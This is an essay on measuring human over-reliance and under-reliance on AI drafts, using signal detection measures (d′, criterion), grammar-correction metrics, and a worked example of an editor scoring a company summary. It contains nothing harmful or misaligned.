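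Comments can help separate luck from judgement. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies language models that check recommendations, but its approach would work with people. An overseer that is suspicious of everything will reject some errors by accident, so the study records "right-reason hits", in which the overseer names the criterion that the recommendation violated. It also classifies 934 reasons that the models gave for rejecting correct recommendations. Some cited real evidence against the recommendation, while others objected only that nothing had confirmed it.

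A comment can be just as useful for a false alarm. If the Norvik editor had written "10.6% according to the income statement" beside the margin figure, a reviewer could have checked the statement and seen that the editor had read the wrong column. Misreading a column is a different problem from distrusting the AI and needs a different remedy. But people may supply a tidy reason after the fact, and they rarely comment on lines they leave alone, which they may not have read.

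Keystroke logs can't show what the editor was thinking. Koponen and colleagues note that during a pause an editor may be planning the next correction, assessing the last one or doing something else entirely. Eye-tracking is better evidence of whether someone read a passage, though using it this way means assuming that people attend to what they look at. The eye tracker Koponen and colleagues used in some sessions was not accurate enough to show which word a student was looking at. A scorer who only needs to know whether the editor looked at a paragraph could use less precise data.

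Interviews can explain puzzling patterns in the counts. Koponen and Salmi describe a 2014 study by Flanagan and Christensen, who interviewed three trainee translators and read their essays about an editing task. The trainees had interpreted the style guidelines differently, and said they had spent a lot of time on unnecessary stylistic changes. Under broad scoring, those changes would be false alarms and might look like distrust of the machine, even though clearer instructions would have prevented many of them.

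A scorer can also question the editor about the content. Peh and colleagues measure the candidate's own understanding with the AI switched off. After the editor submits the Norvik summary, the scorer could ask how many service centres the company opened and where the annual report says so. An editor who checked that claim should be able to answer, even though the figure in the draft was right.

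## Computing sensitivity and willingness to edit

Sorting gives the scorer four counts, from which two rates follow. The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of wrong units, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of right units. Peh and colleagues score corrected errors and changed true statements with the standard formulas for sensitivity and criterion:

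d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal distribution (the bell curve), measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

### The two curves behind the formulas

The formulas assume that the editor's doubt about right claims follows one bell curve, and that doubt about wrong claims follows another of the same width, centred at a higher level of doubt. Sensitivity is the distance between the two centres. Landy points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that shifting or stretching the scale of doubt doesn't change the predicted rates, so we can put the centre of the right-claim curve at 0 and give both curves a standard deviation of 1.

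Suppose the editor's threshold is at t. The part of the right-claim curve above t is the false-alarm rate, so t lies −z(F) above that curve's centre. The part of the wrong-claim curve above t is the hit rate, so that curve's centre lies z(H) above t. Adding the two distances gives the distance between the centres, z(H) − z(F), which is d′.

The criterion is the same threshold measured from the midpoint between the curves, so c is t − d′/2. Landy measures it from the centre of the noise curve, which makes every value larger by d′/2. When c is 0, the share of wrong claims the editor misses equals the share of right claims they spoil. At this criterion, an editor with a d′ of 1 has a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. With a d′ of 3, the rates are 93% and 7%.

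### Rates of 0 and 1

The formulas break down when an editor catches every error or spoils nothing, because z(1) is infinite and z(0) is minus infinity. Both happen often in a draft with only a few errors. Peh and colleagues use the log-linear correction, which adds one half to each of the four counts:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (wrong units + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (right units + 1)

The main alternative to the log-linear rule changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of units in the group. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the two rules by simulating experiments with 20 to 400 trials and a known d′. The log-linear rule was usually less biased, and its average estimate was always somewhat low, while the alternative's could be too high or too low. When the true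 d′ was 3 and false alarms were rare, the average estimate from 100 trials was 2.98 with the log-linear rule and 3.12 with the alternative. When the true d′ was 1 and the false-alarm rate was 95%, the alternative's average was 0.56.

The log-linear correction matters little in a large experiment. In an example from Landy with 60 signal trials and 60 noise trials, it lowers d′ from 1.17 to 1.15. But the Norvik summary has only five wrong claims, and the correction lowers its d′ under strict scoring from 1.75 to 1.53. In *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that the number of trials and the difficulty of the task also distort the estimate.

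### The Norvik editor's scores

Under strict scoring, the Norvik editor has 3 hits out of 5 and 1 false alarm out of 15. The corrected rates are 3.5/6 = 0.583 and 1.5/16 = 0.094, whose z values are 0.21 and −1.32. Sensitivity is therefore 0.21 + 1.32 = 1.53, and the criterion is (1.32 − 0.21)/2 = 0.55. The table repeats this calculation for other ways of scoring the same edits.

| Choice | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
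|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | 3 of 5 | 1 of 15 | 1.53 | 0.55 |
| Broad scoring | 4 of 5 | 3 of 15 | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| Successful repairs as hits, any change as a false alarm | 3 of 5 | 3 of 15 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Only changes of meaning count | 4 of 5 | 1 of 15 | 1.99 | 0.32 |
| Strict scoring with words as units | 3 of 5 | 1 of 295 | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Strict scoring with the draft's margin relabelled as wrong | 4 of 6 | 0 of 14 | 2.20 | 0.73 |

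Sensitivity barely changes between strict and broad scoring, while the criterion falls from 0.55 to almost zero. Broad scoring adds one hit and two false alarms, which raises both rates and makes the editor look more willing to edit but about as good at telling wrong claims from right ones. Other editors' scores could change quite differently. For example, an editor who reworded ten right claims would have much lower sensitivity under broad scoring.

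The third row follows Peh and colleagues and gives the lowest d′. The last two rows show how much d′ depends on work done before any edit is scored. Counting words instead of claims adds 1.25, and correcting one label adds 0.67. The edits are identical in every row, so a reported d′ means little without its unit and scoring rule. One more successful repair would have raised the strict score from 1.53 to 1.99, so a score from a single draft needs a standard error.

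### A score for doing nothing

An editor who returns the Norvik summary untouched has no hits and no false alarms. This shows no ability to tell right claims from wrong ones, so d′ should be 0. But the log-linear correction gives a hit rate of 0.5/6, or 8.3%, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/16, or 3.1%, so d′ is 0.48. This happens because the correction adds 0.5 to each count, which is a larger share of five claims than of fifteen. For the same reason, an editor who changed all 20 claims would get −0.48 under broad scoring.

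More data hardly helps. With 500 wrong claims and 1,500 right ones, the idle editor still scores 0.31. The problem is far worse with words as units, because there are then 5 wrong words and 295 right ones. The idle editor then scores 1.55, slightly more than the real editor's strict score with claims as units.

Hautus found that the log-linear rule always underestimated d′ in simulations that varied the true d′, the criterion and the number of trials. The simulations did not vary the balance between signal and noise, and edited drafts are nearly always unbalanced, so the rule may not always underestimate d′ for them.

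The remedy is to add amounts proportional to the size of each group. For Norvik, this adds 0.25 to the hits and to the misses, and 0.75 to the false alarms and to the correct rejections. The total added is still 2. The idle editor's rates become 0.25/5.5 and 0.75/16.5, which are both 4.5%, so d′ is 0. It is also 0 for anyone whose raw hit and false-alarm rates are equal. The real editor's d′ becomes 1.48 under strict scoring and 1.50 under broad scoring, with criteria of 0.51 and 0.

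Medical statisticians have met this problem in trials where nobody in one group had the outcome under study. In *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency*, Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene describe a correction, proposed by Sweeting and colleagues, based on the reciprocal of the opposite group's size. For Norvik, the reciprocals are 1/15 for the wrong claims and 1/5 for the right ones. Their ratio is 1 to 3, the same as that of wrong claims to right ones (5 to 15), so this is the proportional correction in another form.

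The choice of correction can change a conclusion. In one example, Friedrich and colleagues combined six trials of the blood thinner heparin, with 8 lung clots among 245 patients in one group and none among 292 in the other. When they included the trials in which nobody had a clot, the odds ratio was statistically significant if they added 0.5 to each count but not if they used the opposite-group correction. They also cite simulation studies suggesting that adding 0.5 generally biases common estimates of the odds ratio when events are rare. These results concern odds ratios rather than d′, but Hautus considers the log odds ratio closely related to d′, and the imbalance has the same cause.

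I would use the proportional correction for edited drafts. A scorer who prefers the ordinary correction, perhaps to match earlier studies, should at least publish the idle editor's score as a baseline.

### The best criterion

Reluctance to edit is not a fault in itself, because how readily someone should edit depends on how common errors are and on how much harm it does to miss an error or to change correct text. Signal detection theory gives a formula for the best threshold.

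Suppose a miss has a loss of M, a harmful edit has a loss of D, and the other two outcomes have no loss. Suppose also that changing a wrong claim always fixes it and changing a right one always spoils it. If the editor thinks a claim has a probability p of being wrong, the expected loss is p × M for leaving it and (1 − p) × D for changing it. Changing it is better when the odds that it is wrong, p/(1 − p), are greater than D/M. If the two losses are equal, the editor should change any claim that is more likely wrong than right. If a miss is five times as bad as a harmful edit, the editor should change any claim with more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong.

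Before reading a Norvik claim, the odds that it is wrong are 5 to 15, or one third. The editor's doubt then changes those odds. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier that amount of doubt is for a wrong claim than for a right one. So the editor should make a change when the likelihood ratio is greater than

β* = (right claims / wrong claims) × (D / M)

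Peh and colleagues give a fuller version that also assigns values to hits and correct rejections. It adds the value of a correct rejection to D and the value of a hit to M.

For two bell curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ multiplied by the distance from the midpoint. The best criterion is therefore

c* = ln(β*) / d′

If a miss and a harmful edit are equally bad, β* for Norvik is 3. Using the strict d′ of 1.53, c* is 1.10/1.53, or about 0.72. If a miss is five times as bad as a harmful edit, β* falls to 0.6 and c* to about −0.33. The next table shows what an editor with this d′ would achieve on average at each criterion, with costs in units of one harmful edit.

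| Criterion | Errors caught, of 5 | Right claims spoiled, of 15 | Cost if mistakes cost the same | Cost if a miss costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (the editor's own) | 2.9 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.72 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 13.1 |
| −0.33 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |

In the bottom row, the editor spoils a third of the correct claims to catch one or two more errors. That is the best someone with this sensitivity can do when misses are that harmful. Checking more claims against the annual report would work much better, because it raises d′.

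### Reading reliance from the gap

The gap between an editor's criterion, c, and the best one, c*, indicates whether they rely on the AI too much or too little. If c is above c*, the editor leaves too much of the draft alone, which is over-reliance. If c is below c*, they change too much, which is under-reliance. With equal costs, the Norvik editor's gap is 0.55 − 0.72 = −0.17, a slight under-reliance that adds almost no cost, as the table shows. If a miss costs five times as much, the gap is 0.89, and the same edits show marked over-reliance. Evaluators therefore have to set the costs before they can say which way an editor erred, and ideally before anyone has seen the edits.

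Peh and colleagues describe over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes". They mean lenient towards the AI's errors, which corresponds to a high c. Signal detection researchers usually use "lenient", "lax" or "liberal" for a low criterion, where the person responds readily, so a reader who confused the two conventions would mistake over-reliance for the opposite fault.

The best criterion also depends on the editor's sensitivity. With equal costs, an editor with a d′ of only 0.5 has a c* of 2.20, which means changing hardly anything. This is sensible because most of the draft is right and the editor is poor at telling which parts are wrong. Comparing two editors' raw criteria can therefore mislead if their sensitivities differ. As d′ approaches 0, c* becomes useless because the formula divides by d′.

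A gap also doesn't necessarily reveal an attitude to AI. Landy reports that when errors are rare, or when misses and false alarms are not equally serious, people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Such a person will edit a mostly correct draft too readily if misses and false alarms are equally serious, and will edit too little when misses are very serious. The Norvik editor's two gaps fit this pattern. The editor might have treated a colleague's draft the same way, and only a comparison with human-written drafts could show whether it mattered that an AI wrote the draft.

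### Precision, recall, F-scores and kappa

People who evaluate grammar software mostly use precision, recall and F-scores instead. Precision is the share of changes that were needed, or hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms. Recall is another name for the hit rate. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and other F-scores give more weight to one of them.

Precision, recall and F1 don't use the number of correct rejections, which is an advantage when nobody can say how many right units a draft contains. Under strict scoring, the Norvik editor has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 0.67, whether the units are claims or words.

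However, these measures depend on how common errors are. Chodorow and colleagues show this with two hypothetical systems that flag units at random. In the first case, 20% of the units are wrong and the system flags 20% of all units. In the second, 40% are wrong and the system flags 30% of all units.

| | 20% wrong, 20% flagged | 40% wrong, 30% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.20 | 0.30 |
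| F1 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0 |

The second system looks better on three of the four measures but is no more skilled. When a system flags units at random, its precision equals the share of units that are wrong, and its recall equals the share of units it flags. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and d′ are both 0 for both systems because each system flags wrong and right units at the same rate.

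Kappa is a fair test of whether an editor beats chance, but it does not stay constant for an editor who does. Take someone who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 10% of right claims, first in a draft where a quarter of the claims are wrong and then in one where only 5% are:

| | 25% of claims wrong | 5% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 67% | 24% |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.29 |
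| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |

If a company switched to a better AI model, its editors could appear to get worse on the first three measures without changing. Chodorow and colleagues mention other complaints about kappa. It gives more weight to correct decisions about the rarer class than about the more common one, which may be desirable when errors are the main concern. Several other measures also correct for chance in different ways, and researchers disagree about which is best.

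Precision is still useful to reviewers because, unlike d′, it gives the share of an editor's changes that were needed. F1 is a reasonable fallback for ranking editors who worked on the same draft when the draft's correct units can't be counted. For comparisons across drafts, d′ and c are better, as long as their assumptions hold.

### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption of equal widths is doubtful for drafts. Right claims may raise a similar, low level of doubt, whereas some wrong claims are glaring and others look ordinary. Suppose doubt about wrong claims is centred at 1.5 and has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. An editor with a threshold of 1.5 corrects 50% of the errors and changes 7% of the right claims, which gives a d′ of 1.50. If a warning about AI mistakes lowers the threshold to 0.5, the rates rise to 75% and 31%, and d′ falls to 1.17. The warning would seem to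 have made the editor worse at telling right claims from wrong ones, although it only made them more willing to edit.

Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, studied this problem in memory tests, where people say whether they have seen an item before. They simulated thousands of experiments comparing two groups with the same sensitivity but different readiness to answer "old". With a sound measure, about 5% of these experiments should show a false difference in sensitivity. With all the common measures they tested, including d′, differences in readiness appeared as differences in sensitivity under many conditions. Verde, Macmillan and Rotello (2006) found that more trials can reduce distortions from small samples, but not the bias from unequal widths. A spurious difference caused by this bias is more likely to be statistically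 significant in a larger study, because more data shrinks the random error but not the bias.

Unequal widths also undermine the formula for the best criterion. Landy explains that the two curves then cross twice, so the ideal rule has two thresholds. An editor who followed this rule literally would change both the most suspicious claims and the least suspicious ones.

The model also assumes that the editor decides on each unit separately, based on how doubtful it seems. This assumption fails when several claims must all be true or all be false, or when the editor never read some pages. Peh and colleagues note that test questions sharing a stimulus cause the same problem in psychometrics, where researchers usually treat them as one item.

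Fact-checking may not involve graded doubt. The Norvik editor could have looked up some claims in the annual report, treated those correctly, and guessed about the rest. Landy describes threshold models of this kind, in which a person either detects something or doesn't. If the editor looked up 60% of the claims and changed half of the others at random, the expected hit rate would be 80% and the expected false-alarm rate 20%. Those are the editor's rates under broad scoring, so we can't tell from one pair of rates which account is right. On the lookup account, the natural measure is H − F, which recovers the 60%. Before any correction, d′ would be 1.68 for this editor but 2.11 for one who looked up as many claims and changed only a tenth of the others. Landy also cites experiments in which people's criteria drifted from trial to trial, which seems likely over a long draft too.

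Strict scoring adds another difficulty because a successful repair requires both finding an error and correcting it. Two editors might each act on four of Norvik's five errors and spoil one right claim. If the first repairs all four errors, that editor's strict d′ is 1.99 and criterion c is 0.32. If the second repairs two and replaces the other two with new mistakes, the scores are 1.11 and 0.76. The second editor looks more reluctant to edit, although both made the same decisions about what to change. The lower d′ is a fair measure of the result for a reader of the summary, but the higher c is wrong as a description of the editor's willingness to edit.

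A cleaner method is to calculate d′ and c from broad scoring, then report how the changes turned out. The Norvik editor repaired three of the four wrong claims they changed and spoiled one of the three right claims they changed. These shares can also be used to correct the best criterion, by multiplying M by the chance that a repair succeeds and D by the chance that changing a right claim does harm. With equal costs, β* becomes 3 × (1/3)/(3/4), or 1.33, and c* is 0.20 for the broad d′ of 1.45. The editor's broad criterion is 0.05, so the gap is −0.15, close to the strict figure. This calculation leaves out the time that harmless rewording takes, and shares based on three or four claims are very rough.

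### Curves from confidence ratings

A single pair of rates gives one point on the ROC curve of hits against false alarms. Several points would show whether the two bell curves have equal widths. Researchers can vary the threshold of a piece of software and run it again, but an editor can't edit the same draft afresh five times. Asking for confidence ratings gets several points from one session. Suppose the Norvik editor rated every claim from 1 ("surely right") to 5 ("surely wrong"):

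| Rating | Wrong claims | Right claims | Hits if this rating or higher counts as a response | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 of 5 | 7 of 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 of 5 | 15 of 15 |

The first four rows give four points on the curve. The area under the curve that joins them is 0.82, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong claim has a higher rating than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

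To test whether the two bell curves are equally wide, the scorer converts both rates to z values and plots them again. If the bell-curve model is right, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation for right claims divided by the one for wrong claims. A slope of 1 supports the use of d′. If the slope differs from 1, the scorer can use d_a, which divides the distance between the centres by the square root of the average of the two variances. In the example of the warning about AI mistakes, d_a is 1.18 both before and after the threshold moves. Levi and colleagues recommend d_a because it kept false differences near 5% under almost all the conditions they simulated. A version of the area under the curve that does not assume bell curves failed the same test.

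Ratings also measure doubt directly, so the editor's skill at repair doesn't affect them. And they reduce the need to correct rates of 0 or 1, because scorers can merge neighbouring categories until no such rates remain, as Hautus recommends.

Ratings work only if editors use the whole scale, and Hautus notes that experimenters train people to do so. An editor who has looked up every figure will reasonably answer 1 or 5 each time, which leaves almost no curve to fit. Five wrong claims are far too few to estimate a slope, so the method needs many drafts from the same editor. Like marks and comments, ratings may change how carefully people read or merely justify edits already made. For ordinary office drafts without ratings, a scorer can still try the calculation with a few plausible slopes. If one editor outscores another at every slope tried, unequal widths are unlikely to explain the difference.

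## Combining unit scores into a score for a draft or a person

The simplest score for a whole draft is the fall in the number of wrong claims. In the Norvik summary, that number fell from five to three, or by 40%. An editor who fixed two errors and spoiled no correct claims would get the same score.

### Weighted accuracy and improvement

Felice and Briscoe designed a score that separates these two editors. It starts from accuracy, the share of units that are right at the end, and gives extra weight, *w*, to everything the editor did:

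weighted accuracy = (*w* × hits + correct rejections) / (*w* × hits + correct rejections + *w* × false alarms + misses + ½(*w* + 1) × wrong repairs)

They set *w* at 2. The Norvik editor has three hits, fourteen correct rejections (counting the two rewordings), one false alarm, one miss and one wrong repair, for a score of 20/24.5, or about 0.82. The untouched draft scores 15/20, or 0.75, at any value of *w*.

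The improvement score is the share of the possible gain that the editor achieved. A perfect version would score 1, which is 0.25 above the untouched draft, and the Norvik editor achieved about 27% of that gain. The editor who fixed two errors and did nothing else gets 45%. When a final version scores below the untouched draft, the formula divides the final version's score by the draft's and subtracts 1, so the scale runs from −1 (everything wrong) to 1 (everything right).

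An editor who repairs one claim and spoils another leaves accuracy unchanged, but the weighted score falls slightly. On the Norvik draft, it takes about 1.4 successful repairs to offset each harmful edit. This ratio approaches two as the share of correct claims in the draft approaches 100%.

If the scorer compares words instead of meanings, it counts the two harmless rewordings as false alarms. Weighted accuracy then falls to 0.68 and improvement to −0.09, so the same summary now counts as worse than the draft. Anyone who uses this score for human editors therefore needs to match by meaning first.

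When Felice and Briscoe applied the score to 12 systems from the 2014 grammar-correction contest, only one scored higher than the unedited text. That system made 19 correct repairs and 7 wrong or unneeded changes. The system with the most correct repairs (386) also made 641 wrong or unneeded changes and ranked eleventh.

Human judges ranked the systems differently from the improvement score. In *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics*, Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2015) had three native English speakers compare the outputs of the same 12 systems, which produced 28,146 pairwise judgements. The speakers ranked the system with 386 repairs first and the improvement score's winner below the unedited text. Across all the systems, the rank correlation between the improvement score and the human ranking was −0.005, while the judges' correlations with one another were about 0.7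 to 0.8.

Napoles and colleagues suggest that automatic scores may go wrong partly because they treat all errors alike, although readers mind a missing verb much more than a missing comma. The weights may also be at fault, since readers evidently liked a system that repaired a lot of text but also spoiled a lot. But some of the disagreement between the scores and readers came from how the score combined results across sentences, and the same problem arises when an editor works on several drafts.

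### Choosing the costs

Grammar-correction researchers penalize needless changes more than missed errors. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) explain in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* that leaving an error alone does less harm in practice than correcting it wrongly, and that language learners in particular should not receive false corrections.

The same weighting makes sense for an AI draft when the editor knows less about the subject than the AI does, or when a later reviewer will check the AI's claims but trust anything a colleague has changed. It makes much less sense for a summary that goes straight to investors, because they will read a wrong dividend figure as the company's own statement, and it hardly matters to them whether the AI or the employee got it wrong.

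Changing *w* can't reverse the priorities. A value below 1 would make missed errors weigh more than harmful edits, but it would also make repairing a wrong claim worth less than leaving a right one alone. It is easier to set the costs directly. If M is again the cost of a miss and D the cost of a harmful edit, the expected cost of a draft after editing is

wrong claims × (1 − H) × M + right claims × F × D

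where H and F are the strict hit and false-alarm rates. For a draft already edited, the scorer just adds up the costs of the errors that remain. The table does this for the Norvik draft under two sets of costs. A wrong repair costs 1.5 in both, halfway between the other two errors.

| Editor | Harmful edit costs 2, miss costs 1 | Harmful edit costs 1, miss costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (draft untouched) | 5 | 10 |
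| The Norvik editor | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Cautious: fixes two errors, spoils nothing | 3 | 6 |
| Bold: fixes all five errors, spoils three right claims | 6 | 3 |

The cautious editor is the best of the three under one set of costs and the worst under the other. With harmful edits costing double, the bold editor did more harm than good. (Weighted accuracy is kinder and gives the bold editor an improvement of 0.14, because it doubles the credit for repairs along with the penalty for damage.)

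Costs can also differ from claim to claim. Suppose a wrong dividend is five times as serious as any other error. The Norvik draft's cost then falls from 9 to 7, so the editor removed 22% of the harm, not 40%. Like the costs, these severity weights need to be set before anyone sees the edits.

### Rules that do not average

Every score so far lets good work in one place make up for bad work in another. Peh and colleagues don't allow this in their test of working with AI. Their marking scheme treats catching the errors and leaving right content alone as separate objectives, and a candidate has to meet both to pass. They give no partial credit within an objective, so a candidate who spots four errors out of five hasn't met the first one.

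The scoring rules also cap an item's score if the work contains a serious failure. The candidate receives the lower of the score they earned and the maximum allowed for that failure. An error that would mislead the recipient or harm the organisation caps the score below the most basic level, while a lapse of care, such as a template field left blank, only caps it below the passing standard. The rules deduct no marks and count each fault only once.

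To keep the list of serious failures from growing arbitrarily, Peh and colleagues propose four conditions:

- the error is in the delivered work or in the recorded use of the AI
- the recipient would act wrongly on it, or it would harm or embarrass the organisation
- someone can point to it
- a competent person working without AI would almost never make it

Norvik's dividend clearly meets the first three conditions. The fourth is debatable, because people do transpose digits, though a careful employee would presumably check a dividend before announcing it. The margin is a weaker case, since reading a figure from the wrong column is an ordinary human slip. It is odd that this protects the editor, since investors would be misled either way. The fourth condition is better for judging whether someone is competent to use an AI than whether a document is fit to send.

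Medicine has precedents for ceilings. Peh and colleagues cite data from one medical school where many candidates with high overall marks had missed actions essential to patient safety. Some licensing examinations fail a candidate for certain critical errors, whatever their other marks.

All-or-nothing rules are harsh on a single draft, however. An excellent editor might correct 90% of errors and spoil only 2% of right claims. If each claim is independent, that editor's chance of getting all 20 Norvik claims right is 0.9⁵ × 0.98¹⁵, or about 44%, so the editor would fail more often than not. Peh and colleagues had the same problem when grading whole tests taken by simulated candidates. With one item in each area of skill, a single careless fault failed the area and therefore the test. With two shorter items in each area, the fault averaged out, but a leak of private information still failed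 the candidate. A workable compromise is to average ordinary errors over several drafts and keep the ceiling for a short list of errors that averaging should not hide.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole draft

Many studies record only whether a person accepted the AI's output, without scoring its units. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI output for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up council meeting minutes. In each task the AI presented a plan and then a draft based on it. For three of the tasks, the researchers planted one error in the plan, which carried over into the draft. They counted accepting one of these three outputs as over-reliance and rejecting one of the two sound outputs as under-reliance.

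Over-reliance and under-reliance are a miss rate and a false-alarm rate with the whole draft as the unit. The experiment tested whether prompts could lower them. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen if an important step failed, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompt. Over-reliance was significantly lower in the group that looked for assumptions, where it was lowest, than in the group that considered a failed step, where it was highest. Neither group differed significantly from the group with no prompt. Under-reliance did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

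Accept-or-reject rates suit decisions about a whole draft, such as whether to send a letter or ask the AI for another, but they give little information about repair. They also require a supply of error-free drafts, which may not exist. If a quarter of claims are wrong, as in the Norvik summary, and errors occur independently, only about 3 in 1,000 drafts of 20 claims would be error-free, leaving almost none from which to measure under-reliance.

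Five judgements are too few to tell us much about one person. Each participant in this experiment had three chances to over-rely and two to under-rely, so the over-reliance and under-reliance rates describe groups.

### Similarity between draft and final version

Another shortcut is to measure how much of the AI's text survives. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write two short pieces about an O. Henry story, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. They compared each piece with the AI's suggestion for that task on vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning and sentiment.

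They also scored pieces by people who had not seen the suggestion, which was their most useful precaution. On the measure of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, those pieces averaged 0.64 and pieces by people who had seen the suggestion averaged 0.68, a difference that was not statistically significant. So most of what looks like borrowing on this measure was there without any AI, because everyone was writing about the same story. Overlap in vocabulary also rose only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.108, though the effect was clearer in the task where the AI supplied a complete answer instead of an outline.

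Welzel and Vincent state that similarity measures adoption, not over-reliance. They had checked that the suggestions contained no false or misleading content, so a participant who borrowed heavily may have been relying on the AI sensibly.

Similarity, like the share of claims changed, doesn't distinguish repairs from damage. Suppose two editors of the 300-word Norvik summary each change five figures and nothing else.

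| | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
| Which figures changed | One in each of the five wrong claims, all corrected | One in each of five right claims, all made wrong |
| Share of words unchanged | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Hits | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| False alarms | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| d′ (proportional correction) | 3.38 | −1.30 |
| Wrong claims at the end | 0 | 10 |

Similarity is still useful because a company could calculate it for every document it produces, without reference labels. A sudden rise might mean that people had stopped editing, but the company would need labelled units to tell whether they had stopped because the drafts had improved.

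### Pooling counts or averaging scores

A score for a person has to combine results from several drafts. Pooling adds up the counts from all the drafts and calculates one score from the totals, so every error counts equally. Averaging calculates a score for each draft and takes the mean, so every draft counts equally. Suppose an editor catches nine of ten errors in a long report and neither of the two errors in a short letter. The pooled hit rate is 9 out of 12, or 75%, while the average of 90% and 0% is 45%.

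In grammar correction, the choice between pooling counts and averaging sentence scores can determine whether a score agrees with human rankings. In *There's No Comparison*, Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2016) compared both versions of the improvement score with a human ranking of the 12 contest systems. The rank correlation was −0.055 when they pooled the counts and 0.769 when they averaged the sentence scores. For M2, the scorer that looks for a route through the reference edits, averaging slightly lowered the correlation, from 0.692 to 0.648.

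They say they don't fully understand why. One possible reason they give is that pooling spreads a system's correct repairs over all the sentences, including those where it neglected to make any. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, point to a mismatch that may also matter. Human rankings come from comparing systems one sentence at a time, so a score built from sentence scores is closer to what the judges did.

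Later results mostly favour averaging. Kobayashi and colleagues tested a dozen newer neural systems and found that averaging sentence scores raised M2's correlation with human rankings of sentences from 0.66 to 0.80, and ERRANT's from 0.56 to 0.76. They warn that a single correlation can mislead, because their results changed a good deal depending on which systems they included and whether the judges assessed edits or sentences. Twelve systems is also a small sample, and a score that correlates with readers' preferences may not accurately measure an editor's judgement.

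For d′, both methods have a defect. Averaging fails when each draft contains few errors. For example, an editor might work on ten drafts of 20 claims, each with one error, and fix six of the errors without spoiling any correct claims. With the proportional correction, d′ is 3.38 for each draft where the editor fixed the error and 0 for each of the others. The average is 2.03, but it mostly reflects the proportional correction. Pooling the same counts gives 2.83.

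Pooling drafts gives the wrong d′ when the editor's willingness to edit changes from draft to draft. Suppose an editor has a d′ of 2 throughout. In one draft, they edit lightly, correcting 50% of the errors and spoiling 2% of the right claims. In another, they edit heavily, correcting 98% of the errors and spoiling 50% of the right claims. If the two drafts have the same number of errors and the same number of right claims, the pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28, more than a third below the editor's actual d′.

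When the aim is only to rank editors who worked on the same drafts, a scorer can avoid the choice by following the human judges' procedure. For each draft, the scorer records which of two editors left the better version, then ranks the editors from the results. The ranking doesn't show how large the differences are or whether even the best editor is good enough.

### How uncertain a score is

The usual approximation for the standard error of d′ is the square root of

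H(1 − H) / [wrong units × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [right units × φ(z(F))²]

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. With the Norvik editor's corrected strict rates of 0.583 and 0.094, the two parts are 0.32 and 0.20. Their sum is 0.52, so the standard error is about 0.72. The editor's d′ of 1.53 therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.9, which runs from almost no ability to tell right claims from wrong ones to a very good one.

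The criterion is more certain, because its standard error is half as large, but its interval still runs from about −0.15 to 1.26. The best criterion when both kinds of error are equally bad, 0.72, is well inside that range, so the slight under-reliance calculated for this editor could be chance. The approximation is rough with only five wrong claims, but it is broadly right. One ordinary draft is enough to give an editor feedback on particular claims, but far too little to grade the editor.

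The standard error of d′ falls slowly as drafts are added. If all drafts resembled Norvik's and every claim were independent, it would take 13 drafts to reduce it to 0.2. Comparing two editors would take more, about 33 drafts each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 between their d′ values.

Claims in the same draft are not independent, though, so even these numbers are optimistic. An editor who is tired, rushed or unfamiliar with the subject will do worse on all the claims in a draft. If hits on any two errors in the same draft have a correlation of ρ, and each draft contains *m* errors, the variance of the overall hit rate is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.2, the 50 errors in ten Norvik drafts provide about as much information as 28 independent errors.

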